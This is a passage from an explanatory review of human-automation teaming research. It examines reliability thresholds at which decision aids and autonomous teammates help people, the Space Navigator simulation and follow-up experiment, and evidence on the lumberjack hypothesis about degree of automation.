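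The same calculation shows that a 70 percent threshold means little unless we also know how common dangerous situations are. An alarm with a sensitivity and specificity of 70 percent would be right in seven alarms out of ten if half the situations were dangerous, but in only about one out of 43 if 1 percent were. A manufacturer could find that the alarm helped in the laboratory, then install it where danger is much rarer and users would soon learn to ignore it. If 1 percent of situations are dangerous and an alarm catches 90 percent of them, it must sound in fewer than one in a hundred safe situations for half its alarms to be true. According to Wickens and Colcombe, more than half of the alarms from some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts may be false.

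An aid can help even when most of its alarms are false. In the search experiment by St. John and Manes, only 23 percent of the cues were correct, yet the aid produced a large benefit. Across all their studies, Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between the share of true alarms and the benefit of the aid. How much each false alarm disrupts the user's work seems to matter more than how many there are. Glancing at a marked spot on a screen takes a moment, but pilots who stop inspecting a target to read four gauges may lose track of what they were doing.

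Rare events also make it hard to say how reliable an aid is. Rein and colleagues wanted to judge the aviation agency's conflict-prediction software against their 65 percent threshold. The agency's engineers had tested it on about 17,000 pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, most of which were never in danger. When Rein and colleagues counted every safe pair that the software correctly ignored as a success, it scored above 72 percent, the top of their interval, which made it clearly good enough. When they counted none of those pairs, it scored below 39 percent, the bottom of the interval, which made it clearly inadequate.

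The studies behind the threshold have the same problem. The figure of 64 percent for the less reliable drone alarms does not count correct silences. One of those alarms caught 94 percent of failures, and two-thirds of its warnings were true. The same data include an aid from an experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues that caught only 40 percent of signals, and only 40 percent of its alarms were true. Its reliability is given as 95 percent because it was silent in so many uneventful cases. If those silences were not counted, the figure would be 25 percent. Rein and colleagues plotted both aids on the same axis, as Wickens and Dixon had done with reliability figures from different studies. Part of the slope, and therefore part of the threshold, could come from differences in how experimenters calculated reliability.

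An evaluator would do better to report hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences separately, along with how often the event occurs.

### How well people use a good aid

Poor aids caused the harm in the drone experiments. Even with a good aid, people may get only part of the possible benefit. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, the aid was right 93 percent of the time, but participants fell well short of ideally combining the aid's judgments with their own.

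Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in squares where the split was 52 to 48 percent. They did this alone and with the aid in separate blocks of 100 trials, after 50 practice trials of each kind. They knew how reliable the aid was, learned after every trial whether their answer had been correct, and had no other task, so conditions were close to ideal for learning to use an aid well.

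In the first experiment, participants were right about 84 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the aid. The aid was therefore well above the reliability needed to help, but participants would have done better to copy its answer every time. Their sensitivity rose by 0.48, less than a third of the roughly 1.5 they would have gained by ideally combining their own judgments with the aid's.

Telling people how confident the aid was in each answer seems to have made no difference to how much they improved. Participants in the first experiment saw its confidence as a number after each judgement, while those in a second experiment saw only "blue" or "orange" and improved by about the same amount, 0.55. In a third experiment, Bartlett and McCarley brought the number back and awarded points for correct answers and deducted them for wrong ones. The improvement was 0.58, still little more than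 a third of the ideal.

The participants were more willing to answer "orange" after the aid said "orange", but they shifted less than an ideal user would have. Similar partial reliance hurt the students with the 60 percent reliable aids, because they gave some weight to advice that deserved almost none. People who always give an aid moderate weight will lose accuracy with a bad aid and miss much of the benefit of a good one.

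Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in a broader survey, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which analysed 370 effects from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI, but to fall short of the AI when the AI was more accurate. Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

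Individual experiments vary a lot around the average, but the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues examined in 2026 show much the same pattern. Aids in recent studies therefore seem to pass break-even quite often, and the more common failure is that people discard good advice.

If only accuracy on the dot task mattered, the best design would be to remove the person and use the 93 percent reliable aid's answers. That would be less attractive in a hospital or a cockpit, where people often have information that the software lacks and someone has to deal with its mistakes. Mistakes there can also matter more than in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, where a wrong answer lost participants five points at most.

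## The 90 percent estimate for teammates and its test with people

The claim that an autonomous teammate must be more than 90 percent reliable to help comes from a computer simulation. In *Predicting the Effects of Automation Reliability Rates on Human-Automation Team Performance*, Hillesheim and Rusnock (2016) simulated people playing a game with a software agent and found that they did worse with an agent that was 90 percent reliable than without one. *Analysis of Human and Agent Characteristics on Human-Agent Team Performance and Trust*, Hillesheim's master's thesis (2017), reports their experiment to check this result with real players, who coped with the agent's errors far better than the simulated players did.

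### The game

Space Navigator is a tablet game that resembles a simple form of air traffic control. Four planets of different colours stay in fixed places on the screen. Every two seconds a spaceship in one of the four colours enters from the edge, and the player uses a finger to draw a line from it to the planet of the same colour. The ship follows the line at a constant speed and vanishes when it arrives. The player can redraw the line at any time.

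Each ship that reaches its planet earns 100 points, and passing over a bonus marker on the way earns another 50. When two ships collide, both disappear and the player loses 100 points for each ship. The player also loses 10 points for every second a ship spends in a no-fly zone.

The agent is an autonomous teammate because it draws a straight line from a ship to a planet without asking the player. It ignores other ships, bonuses and no-fly zones, so the player has to prevent collisions. The player can check every route and change it.

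The data for the simulation came from an earlier experiment by Bindewald and colleagues, in which 36 adults played the game. After five practice games alone, each played three sessions of four five-minute games. In each session, they played one game alone and one with each of three agents. Hillesheim and Rusnock used the 108 games with the straight-line agent. If the player had not routed a new ship within two seconds, this agent routed it, always to the right planet. Players averaged 5,027 points alone and about 7,100 with the agent, so a perfectly reliable teammate raised their scores by roughly 40 percent.

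### Simulating a less reliable agent

Hillesheim and Rusnock built their model with software that represents a job as a network of tasks, each with a duration and possible outcomes. They estimated most of these durations and outcomes from the 108 games, including how long players took to redraw a route and how the chance of a collision rose with the number of ships on the screen. With a fully reliable agent, the simulated scores matched the real ones almost exactly.

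They then made the agent send a random share of ships to the wrong planet. After about five seconds the simulated player drew a new route, unless the ship had already collided with another. The 2016 paper covers reliability from 50 to 100 percent in ten-point steps, and the thesis adds every whole percentage from 91 to 99.

| Agent's reliability | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 7,116 |
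| 99 percent | 7,111 |
| 95 percent | 6,067 |
| 92 percent | 5,310 |
| No agent (real players) | 5,027 |
| 91 percent | 4,602 |
| 90 percent | 4,120 |
| 80 percent | 2,864 |
| 70 percent | 1,395 |
| 50 percent | −1,251 |

The human-only score lies between the simulated scores for 91 and 92 percent reliability, so the agent breaks even at about 91.6 percent. This surprised Hillesheim and Rusnock, who had expected a 90 percent reliable agent to help, as fallible human colleagues do. They concluded that designers of independent teammates would probably have to aim for more than 90 percent reliability.

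If watching the agent takes no time or effort, a threshold of 91.6 percent means each error loses about eleven times as much as a correct action gains.

### Why errors were so expensive

A five-minute game has up to 150 ships. In the simulation, a perfect agent adds 2,089 points to the human-only score, or about 14 points per ship. At 90 percent reliability, the agent sends about 15 ships to the wrong planet and the score falls by 2,997 points, an average of 200 for each misrouted ship, even though the simulated player usually corrects the route within seconds. A player loses the same amount when a collision destroys a ship that would otherwise have landed, counting the penalty and the points the ship would have earned.

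In the real game, it seems unlikely that a wrong route does eleven times as much harm, on average, as a correct route does good. Without an agent, a new ship drifts across the screen until the player draws its route. If an agent sends the ship to the wrong planet, the player has to notice the mistake and then draw the correct route. A player without an agent would have to draw that route anyway, so the added harm is mostly the effort of noticing the mistake, though a wrong route might also cause a collision before the player sees it.

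Part of the explanation may be how the model handles collisions. Hillesheim and Rusnock gave a ship on a wrong route the same chance of colliding as one making a complete journey to the right planet, although the wrong route lasted only about five seconds and a complete journey about 12. A ship that survived the wrong route could still collide on its corrected route, so it seems to have faced the risk of a whole journey twice. The original players had never seen the agent choose a wrong planet, so Hillesheim had no data on how long people take to correct that mistake and based the five seconds on his own experience of the game.

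A more important problem is that the simulated players never changed how they worked. They repaired wrong routes at their usual speed, but they didn't watch an unreliable agent more closely or route ships before it could. Real players do both to some extent. *Quantifying Compliance and Reliance Trust Behaviors to Influence Trust in Human-Automation Teams* (Boubin and Rusnock, 2017) analysed how the same 36 people had played. With the straight-line agent, players drew about a third of first routes themselves before its two seconds were up. They also replaced 24 percent of the routes it did draw, although they all led to the right planet. With another of the three agents, which drew curved routes that could miss the planet, players replaced 36 percent.

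Hillesheim and Rusnock acknowledged this limitation in the 2016 paper. They expected people working with an unreliable agent to start doing some of its work in advance, and left that behaviour for later versions of the model.

The simulated score also drops unusually steeply near break-even. It falls by 708 points between 92 and 91 percent reliability, compared with an average of 134 points per percentage point between 90 and 50 percent, although one percentage point corresponds to only 1.5 wrong routes per game. The break-even point is in the middle of this steep drop, which Hillesheim does not explain. He also reports that scores differed significantly between every pair of reliability levels, although the scores at 99 and 100 percent are five points apart and their confidence intervals almost coincide. The simulation's threshold should not be taken as accurate to a percentage point, even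 for simulated players.

### The 95 percent figure

Hillesheim and Rusnock say their result agrees with a 1996 book chapter by Scerbo on adaptive automation, which takes on more or less work as conditions change. They credit Scerbo with finding that, for certain teaming tasks, people benefit from an automated teammate only if it is more than 95 percent reliable. They don't say which tasks, how he arrived at the figure or what he counted as an error. The thesis repeats the claim without these details.

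This figure is second-hand and needs checking against Scerbo's own account before anyone treats it as independent support. It also could not apply to teammates in general, because a threshold of 95 percent implies that an error does 19 times as much harm as a success does good, if watching the automation takes no effort. In many joint tasks, errors do less harm than that.

### Testing the prediction with 48 people

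For the follow-up experiment, Hillesheim recruited 48 people, most of them students at Ohio State University. They first played four practice games with a fully reliable agent, then 12 four-minute games grouped in pairs. The agent always chose the right planet in the first and last pairs. In the four pairs between, it was 95, 90, 80 or 70 percent reliable, in a random order for each player. Players knew from the instructions that some agents might not be fully reliable, but they did not know the rates.

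Hillesheim also adjusted the simulation to match the new experiment. The thesis gives two sets of average scores for this simulation and doesn't explain why they differ, so the table includes both.

| Agent's reliability | Real players | Matching simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 6,435 | 6,202 |
| 95 percent | 6,436 | 5,690 or 5,842 |
| 90 percent | 6,184 | 5,098 or 5,273 |
| 80 percent | 5,717 | 3,907 or 4,049 |
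| 70 percent | 5,406 | 2,618 or 2,943 |

The simulation's predicted scores were close for a fully reliable agent but became much too low as reliability fell. When reliability dropped from 100 to 70 percent, real players' scores fell by 16 percent, whereas the simulation predicted a fall of 53 or 58 percent. A four-minute game has up to 120 ships, so an agent that is 70 percent reliable sends about 36 of them to the wrong planet. Each error lowered real players' scores by about 30 points, compared with nearly 100 in the simulation. The true loss per error may be slightly higher, because the agent made no errors in the first 40 seconds of each session.

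Hillesheim attributes the difference to people's ability to make up for the agent's mistakes. His data on redrawn routes suggest why this took little effort. On average, players redrew about 63 routes per game, but the agent sent only about 13 ships per game to the wrong planet. Most of the redrawing must have involved ships that were already going to the right place, presumably to avoid collisions or collect bonuses. Someone who already makes 50 changes in four minutes is looking at the routes all the time and can easily fix a wrong one. An agent's errors would probably hurt performance more in a job where the person had no other reason to look at its work.

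More redrawing did not clearly lead to better scores. Hillesheim sorted the players into three groups by how many routes they redrew and how much that number varied. The 27 players in the group that redrew most replaced about 76 routes per game and averaged 6,036 points. A group of 13 who replaced about 50 averaged 6,235, but the difference could easily be due to chance. He describes the first group as highly compliant, while Boubin and Rusnock treat redrawing an agent's route as a failure to comply.

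### How certain the results are

Hillesheim concluded that players did as well with a 95 percent reliable agent as with a perfect one, but did worse when reliability was 90 percent or lower. The scores only partly support this, and some of the thesis's statistics contradict each other.

Each player contributed six scores, one for each pair of games. A suitable analysis would compare each player's scores with one another, so that differences in skill between players did not obscure the agent's effect. The thesis has a table for this kind of analysis, called repeated measures, but its calculation treats the 288 scores as if they came from 288 different people. The table gives a value of 2.89 for the F statistic, which compares the variation between conditions with the remaining variation, but the text gives 24.87. The larger number seems to come from fitting a straight line to the scores, because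 it equals the square of the t statistic for that line. The table can't be right in any case, because the average scores imply much more variation between reliability levels than it shows.

Other totals in the thesis allow a rough repeated-measures analysis. Differences between players account for about 57 percent of the variation in scores, and reliability accounts for about 8 percent. Once the differences between players are removed, F is about 14, which leaves little doubt that reliability affected performance.

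The same calculation gives a margin of error of about 320 points when comparing any of the less reliable agents with the perfect one. Players lost no points on average at 95 percent, but the data are compatible with a true loss of 300. The drop of 251 points at 90 percent is within the margin of error, so it may be due to chance. The losses of 718 points at 80 percent and 1,029 at 70 percent are well outside it. The experiment shows a clear loss by 80 percent but can't establish whether performance begins to fall at 97 percent or at 87.

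Practice may also have affected the comparison. The perfect agent's average includes the first pair of games, when players had the least experience. If players were still improving, those games would lower that average and make the 95 percent agent look better by comparison, although the last pair of games would have the opposite effect.

### What players thought of the agent

Players estimated the agent's reliability at 53 percent on average, far below the 89 percent it actually averaged across all the games by Hillesheim's definition. They noticed when the agent got worse, but their estimates dropped by only about half a percentage point for each point its actual reliability fell.

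Hillesheim uses these estimates to measure trust. They were lower when players reported a higher workload, even after he allowed for the agent's actual reliability. Women's estimates were about 12 percentage points lower than men's, and college graduates' estimates were about 12 points higher than other players', but the sample included only four graduates.

Some of the apparent underestimate may come from players counting errors differently than Hillesheim did. He counted only routes to the wrong planet as errors. If the agent sent two ships to the right planets on crossing paths and they collided, he counted two correct routes. Players were asked only how reliable they believed the automation to be, so a player who had just watched it destroy two ships could reasonably count that against it.

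Someone who believes that an agent is right only half the time has good reason to check its routes, so the players' low opinion of the agent may have helped them catch its mistakes. The experiment did not test this.

### The missing human-only condition

The experiment does not show how reliable the agent must be to help, because none of the 48 participants played without it. One more pair of games without the agent would have provided that baseline.

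The score from the earlier experiment is a rough substitute. Scaled from five minutes to four, 5,027 points becomes about 4,020. Real players scored 5,406 with the 70 percent reliable agent, so on this comparison even the worst agent in the experiment helped considerably, and the break-even reliability would be below 70 percent.

The comparison is weak because the two experiments differed in several ways. The second group was younger and included more women. Their agent routed ships immediately instead of waiting two seconds, and the no-fly zones stayed in one place instead of moving. With a perfect agent, the second group scored 13 percent more per minute than the first. If they would also have scored 13 percent more alone, their baseline would have been about 4,550, well below the 5,406 they scored with the 70 percent reliable agent. To match that alone, they would have had to beat the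 first group's unaided score by 34 percent. That is possible, since fixed no-fly zones make the game easier for an unaided player too, but it would be a large difference.

The break-even reliability for real players of this game is probably well below the simulation's 91.6 percent, and perhaps below 70 percent. The final chapter of the thesis still repeats the simulation's finding that a team needs an agent more than 92 percent reliable to outperform either member alone. It then describes how well people compensated for errors but doesn't revise the threshold, so a reader who looks only for that number could easily miss that the experiment gives reason to doubt it.

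The 2016 paper, the finer-grained simulation in the thesis and Boubin and Rusnock's analysis do not independently confirm one another, because all three draw on the same 36 players. The second experiment used new players, and its results disagreed with the model.

### Comparing 70 percent with 90 percent

Hillesheim and Rusnock compared their threshold with the lower one for decision aids, and took the difference as support for the hypothesis that teammates need to be more reliable. But the two figures come from studies that differ in much more than the automation's role.

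Hillesheim and Rusnock's simulated players could not adapt to a bad agent, but the people in the experiments that Wickens and Dixon pooled could learn to discount a bad aid. This difference could explain some or all of the gap. The experiment with 48 players makes that explanation more plausible, because performance fell much more slowly with real people than in the simulation.

Errors also had more serious consequences in the simulation, where a wrong route could lose a ship, than in a visual search task, where a false alarm might waste a glance. That difference is enough to separate the thresholds even if the automation had the same role in both. How well people perform without automation matters as well. Space Navigator produces a new ship every two seconds, which leaves an unaided player plenty of room to improve, while some people in the alarm experiments were already detecting almost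 every failure.

Finally, the percentages measure different things. If Hillesheim had counted every route that a player chose to replace as an error, the "perfect" agent would have been only about 76 percent reliable, because the original players replaced 24 percent of its routes. By the same count, if players had kept 76 percent of the routes to the right planet and replaced all the wrong ones, the simulation's break-even point would fall from 91.6 percent to 91.6 × 0.76, or about 70 percent. The match with the figure for decision aids is a coincidence, and players may have replaced many good routes just to pick up bonuses. Still, changing only the definition of an error could remove the entire gap.

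To isolate the effect of the role, an experimenter would have to keep the game, the players and the errors the same and change only who acts. In one version, the agent would send ships immediately, as it does now. In another, it would show each route as a faint line and wait for the player to accept it. Each player would also play some games alone.

It is unclear whether the advisory or the autonomous version would have the lower break-even point. With the advisory version, players could reject a wrong suggestion before it did any harm. But with a new ship every two seconds, accepting each correct suggestion would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. If players were busy enough, the advisory version might need to be more reliable than the autonomous one.

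## Experiments that vary how much the automation does

Researchers have come close to isolating the effect of the automation's role in experiments with a simulated battlefield, a robot arm and a nuclear control room. Most of their results suggest that automation helps more when it chooses an action than when it only supplies information, but also does more harm when it fails. These results alone don't show that automation must be more reliable when it chooses the action.

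### Listing options and ranking them

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment in which Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman varied both what the automation did and how often it was right. Participants saw a map of a simulated battlefield with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. Software helped them in one of four ways.

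| Form of help | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them |
| Low decision automation | Every possible pairing, ranked from best to worst |
| Medium decision automation | The three best pairings |
| High decision automation | The single best pairing |

The participant always made the choice, so all four were decision aids. The software's recommendations were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

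When the software was right, participants made more accurate decisions. The improvement was larger with decision automation than with the information display, and it grew as the software narrowed the options from a full ranking to a single choice. Correct decision automation also made participants significantly faster. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three forms of decision automation but not with the information display.

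Crocoll and Coury had found a similar difference in 1990, in an experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also describe. Participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Imperfect automation gave them either information about a target's status or a recommendation about its identity. Bad recommendations did more harm than bad status information.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people who receive only information are misled less by the automation's mistakes because they still have to judge the value of each option. They add that people who receive a recommendation may stop looking for alternatives. But the low form of decision automation showed every option, and accuracy still fell sharply when it ranked them wrongly, so hiding the alternatives can't be the whole explanation.

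However, the comparison may not be entirely fair to the rankings. A wrong ranking directs the participant toward a bad choice, whereas a mistake in a list of distances may not favour any particular choice. Two aids that are each 80 percent reliable can therefore differ in how misleading their errors are.

The harm from wrong recommendations was also greater when the software was 80 percent reliable than when it was 60 percent reliable, probably because participants checked the better software less. This complicates the break-even formula, which treats the loss from an error as fixed. In an invented example, suppose that a right recommendation always raises accuracy by 10 percentage points. A wrong one lowers it by 10 points if the software is 60 percent reliable, but by 30 points if it is 80 percent reliable. The average benefit is then

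- at 60 percent: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points
- at 80 percent: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points

Halving the error rate would not help in this case, because each remaining error does three times as much damage. If the damage rose even faster, the more reliable software would be worse.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate the gathering and analysis of information to a high degree, but should automate decisions only moderately unless they can guarantee 100 percent reliability. That requirement is a reasonable precaution when a wrong decision could kill friendly troops, but it is too strict as a general rule. Even if a wrong recommendation loses 30 times what a right one gains, following the recommendations breaks even when 30 out of 31, or about 97 percent, are right.

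### The lumberjack hypothesis

Researchers call the pattern in the battlefield experiment the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, define it using the degree of automation, or how much of the work the automation does. A higher degree should improve performance and reduce workload when the automation works, but worsen performance when it fails.

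The degree of automation rises when automation does more within a stage of the work or extends to a later stage, such as from analysis to choosing an action. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) illustrates both with a system that helps pilots avoid collisions. It could display all nearby aircraft or only the most threatening one, and it could offer several manoeuvres or order the pilot to climb. Ordering a climb is a higher degree of automation than displaying all the traffic. But it is hard to rank a display that shows only one aircraft against a system that offers several manoeuvres, because the display does more within an earlier stage while the other system extends to a later one. Experiments can therefore compare some designs without ranking every design on a single scale.

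Wickens, Onnasch and two co-authors tested the hypothesis in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the degrees of automation and how well people performed with each, counting two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of +1 means performance always improved as the degree of automation rose, and −1 means it always got worse. The table gives the average across experiments.

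| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong, in the predicted direction, if the degree of automation had no effect.

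The evidence that more automation helps while it works is strong, but the evidence that it does more harm when it breaks down is much weaker. Performance after a breakdown got worse with the degree of automation in only five of the nine experiments. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The meta-analysis also tested whether the losses grow once automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action. Six of the experiments compared automation on both sides of that boundary. The average correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, close to the strongest possible value, but only two of the six experiments had a score for this. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, from the same research group in Berlin, carried out both. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) reports one of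 them, which compared three aids with manual control.

The battlefield experiment was among the six, but its most striking result does not count toward the −0.90. The meta-analysis defined failure performance as how well people did when the automation stopped working and they had to take over. It treated following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness instead, and it had no situation awareness score for the battlefield experiment. The two kinds of failure could have very different consequences. A dispatcher whose routing software crashes knows that she has to plan the routes herself, while one who receives a bad route may not notice the error until two trucks are in each other's way.

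It is also hard to use this boundary to explain why a teammate might need to be more reliable than a decision aid. The boundary separates automation that informs from automation that recommends, but both are decision aids as long as a person decides and acts. If the losses do increase at this boundary, some of the difference in required reliability should appear between two kinds of decision aid, before the automation acts on its own.

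### More harm does not always mean a higher threshold

The lumberjack hypothesis does not imply that automation must be more reliable when it does more. A higher degree of automation could increase the loss from an error and the gain from a success in the same proportion. If watching the automation takes no effort, the break-even point would then stay the same.

Suppose software in the freight yard lists the lanes that will be free. A correct list saves the dispatcher 4 minutes, and a wrong one loses 6. Another program chooses the whole route, saving 10 minutes when it is right and losing 15 when it is wrong. The second program helps more when it is right and does more harm when it is wrong, as the lumberjack hypothesis predicts, but both programs break even when they are right 60 percent of the time.

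| Reliability | Average benefit of the list | Average benefit of choosing the route |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | −1 minute | −2.5 minutes |
| 60 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 80 percent | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 90 percent | 3 minutes | 7.9 minutes if a bad route costs 11 minutes, 7.5 if it costs 15 |

The time lost to a bad route matters less as errors become rarer, so the two figures in the last row are close. Compared with the list, the program that chooses routes loses the dispatcher more time below 60 percent reliability and saves more above it.

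The break-even point rises only if losses grow faster than gains. If a bad route wastes 30 minutes instead of 15, and a good one still saves 10, the program that chooses routes breaks even at 30/40, or 75 percent. To raise the break-even point from 70 to 90 percent, the ratio of loss to gain has to almost quadruple. We cannot tell from the meta-analysis whether this happens, because rankings show which of two results is better but not by how much.

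A designer who could build either program also has to compare them with each other. If S and K are the gain and loss for the list, and S′ and K′ are the larger gain and loss for the program that chooses routes, the two are equally useful at a reliability of

(K′ − K) / (S′ − S + K′ − K)

With a loss of 30 minutes for a bad route, this is 24/30, or 80 percent. Between 75 and 80 percent reliability, the program that chooses routes is better than no automation but worse than the list. Evidence that a higher degree of automation does worse than a lower one therefore doesn't prove that it does worse than no automation.

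### A robot arm and an air traffic display

An experiment with a simulated robot arm comes closer to comparing automation that advises with automation that acts. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) report it in *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, which covers both routine and failure conditions, and Wickens describes the procedure in his talk. Participants had to move the arm to a target without entering hazardous areas, using three camera views to judge its position. One group did this manually, another had an orange line on the screen showing the path, and a third had an autopilot that followed the line for them.

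The automation never failed during participants' several hours of practice or the first six trials of the experiment. On the seventh trial, it had the wrong coordinates, so the orange line led into a table and the autopilot followed it. The hazard alarm failed too. The experimenters also gave the manual group wrong coordinates, which makes the comparison fairer.

While the automation was right, people were faster and more accurate with the orange line than without it, and did better still with the autopilot. On the seventh trial, when the automation was wrong, the arm hit the table or entered a hazardous area most often in the autopilot group. People with the orange line did little worse than those under manual control, even though the line was just as wrong as the autopilot. Because they were steering the arm themselves, they presumably had more opportunity to notice that the line led into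 the table.

These results support the lumberjack hypothesis, but they don't give a break-even point, because the gains are in speed and accuracy, the losses are in collisions, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. An autopilot that is right six times out of seven is worth having if a failure loses less than six times what a successful run gains. Saving a few seconds on each of six runs would hardly make up for damaging a space station on the seventh, but it might make up for a collision in a warehouse.

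The experiment also measured the first failure, which people handle especially badly because they don't expect it. Someone who has already seen the autopilot steer into a table will probably watch it more closely. The loss on the seventh trial may therefore overstate the average loss from automation that fails regularly. But if automation fails once a year, almost every failure may come as a surprise, so the first failure could be the right one to measure.

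Wickens also describes experiments by Trapsilawati and colleagues with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart, which the controller could accept or reject. After several blocks without an error, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. The aid was wrong in one trial out of six, so it was 83 percent reliable.

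Controllers resolved many more conflicts with correct recommendations than they did unaided, but did much worse the first time the aid was wrong. Half of them also had a display that showed the aircraft's altitudes from the side, which the ordinary radar screen does not. This display greatly reduced the harm from the first failure and slightly improved performance when the aid was right. The loss from a wrong recommendation therefore depends on what else the controller can see, so the same aid could have different break-even points in different control rooms.

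These experiments tested only an aid that recommended manoeuvres. They did not include a failure of automation that only informs the controller, so they can't show whether the extra display would help more with automation that recommends or automation that informs. In his talk, Wickens acknowledges that the full experiment remains to be done.

### The dispute over real workplaces

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Wickens and his co-authors found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but only three of the experiments used experts, too few to detect much. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the hypothesis with professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room.

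The operators used a computerised system that helped them test the plant's pressure relief system. They worked manually and with three higher degrees of automation. During some tests, a valve failed to close. With more automation, operators handled this failure no worse and scored better on the experimenters' measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that their results "fail to provide any support for the lumberjack model" and that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

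Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that the failure was in the valve, which was part of the plant, while the software that helped the operators kept working. One would expect good software to help people deal with a broken valve, and this is consistent with the lumberjack hypothesis. In a proper test, the software would stop working, suggest a wrong step or fail to report that the valve was open.

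They also point out that Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. To measure situation awareness, Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator might know that the position of a valve is critical without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch with the system at higher degrees of automation, although Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.

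The first two objections are convincing. The experiment suggests that more automation can help experts deal with faults elsewhere in a plant, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the automation itself is wrong. The objection about ratings is weaker, because operators may report feeling out of touch without performing any worse. Wickens and colleagues are also defending a hypothesis they helped to develop, but they accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they regard it as an open question whether the effect occurs there.

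Jamieson and Skraaning also have a broader objection that a better experiment would not resolve. In a reply to Kaber, they argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can reliably predict how people will perform in them from laboratory results. They would prefer to study such systems directly and draw design principles from what they find. If they are right, the problem affects the lumberjack hypothesis and any reliability threshold that comes from a simple task, including the 70 percent threshold for decision aids. They later examined several airline accidents to show how complicated automation failures can be outside the laboratory.

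The effect does not always appear in simpler experiments either. In a study of drone routing by Calhoun and colleagues, one of the 18 in the meta-analysis, routine performance was worse with a higher degree of automation. *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016), from CATLab at Clemson University, reports that correct automation usually helps performance and incorrect automation usually harms it, particularly at higher degrees. But in an experiment with older adults, higher degrees of automation helped more when the automation was correct and did no more harm when it failed. For those participants, a higher degree would therefore have had a lower break-even point.

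### What these experiments can say about break-even

Each of the main experiments here included people working without the automation, unlike Hillesheim's follow-up experiment with Space Navigator. That baseline is necessary but not sufficient for finding a break-even point.

| Experiment | Forms of automation | Human-only baseline | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | Information and three forms of decision automation | Yes | 20 or 40 percent of recommendations were wrong |
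| Manzey and colleagues' supervisory control task | Three aids | Yes | The aid broke down after working reliably |
| Robot arm | Guide line and autopilot | Yes | The path was wrong on the last of seven trials |
| Air traffic control | Recommended manoeuvres | Yes | One recommendation in six was wrong |
| Nuclear plant | Three degrees of computerised procedures | Yes | A valve failed, but the automation did not |

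To find how reliable each form of automation must be to help, an experimenter has to test it at several levels of reliability, then average the performance over all trials, including those where the automation was wrong. In the robot arm experiment, the automation made only one error per person, at the very end. That design is useful for studying surprise, but it gives a poor estimate of the average effect of automation that is wrong one time in seven.

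The battlefield experiment comes closest to what is needed, because it crossed four forms of automation with two levels of reliability. *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025), a short conference paper, also examines both factors together. Two levels of reliability are enough to estimate break-even only if performance changes linearly with reliability. That is doubtful if people check more reliable automation less, so three or four levels would be much better.

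The battlefield experiment also did not let the software attack without approval. A later version could test an autonomous teammate by putting the software in charge of some units while the participant commanded the rest.

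## How people catch, repair and adapt to a teammate's errors

A person who commands half the units in a battle, or routes half the trucks in a yard, has much to do besides watching the software that handles the rest. The harm from the software's errors depends largely on whether that person notices them, works out what went wrong and fixes it in time. Dealing with these errors may also change how the person works with the software afterwards.

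A weakness at any of these steps reduces the number of errors the person fixes in time. Suppose the dispatcher notices 80 percent of the agent's bad routes, diagnoses 80 percent of those, and fixes 80 percent of those in time. She then fixes 51 percent of all bad routes in time. If a bad route loses 5 minutes when she fixes it in time and 90 when she doesn't, the average loss per bad route is about 46 minutes. With the earlier figures of 10 minutes gained from a good route and 1 minute spent watching, the agent breaks even at 84 percent reliability. If she manages 95 percent at each step, she fixes 86 percent of the bad routes in time, the average loss falls to 17 minutes, and the agent breaks even at 67 percent reliability.

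### Noticing an error

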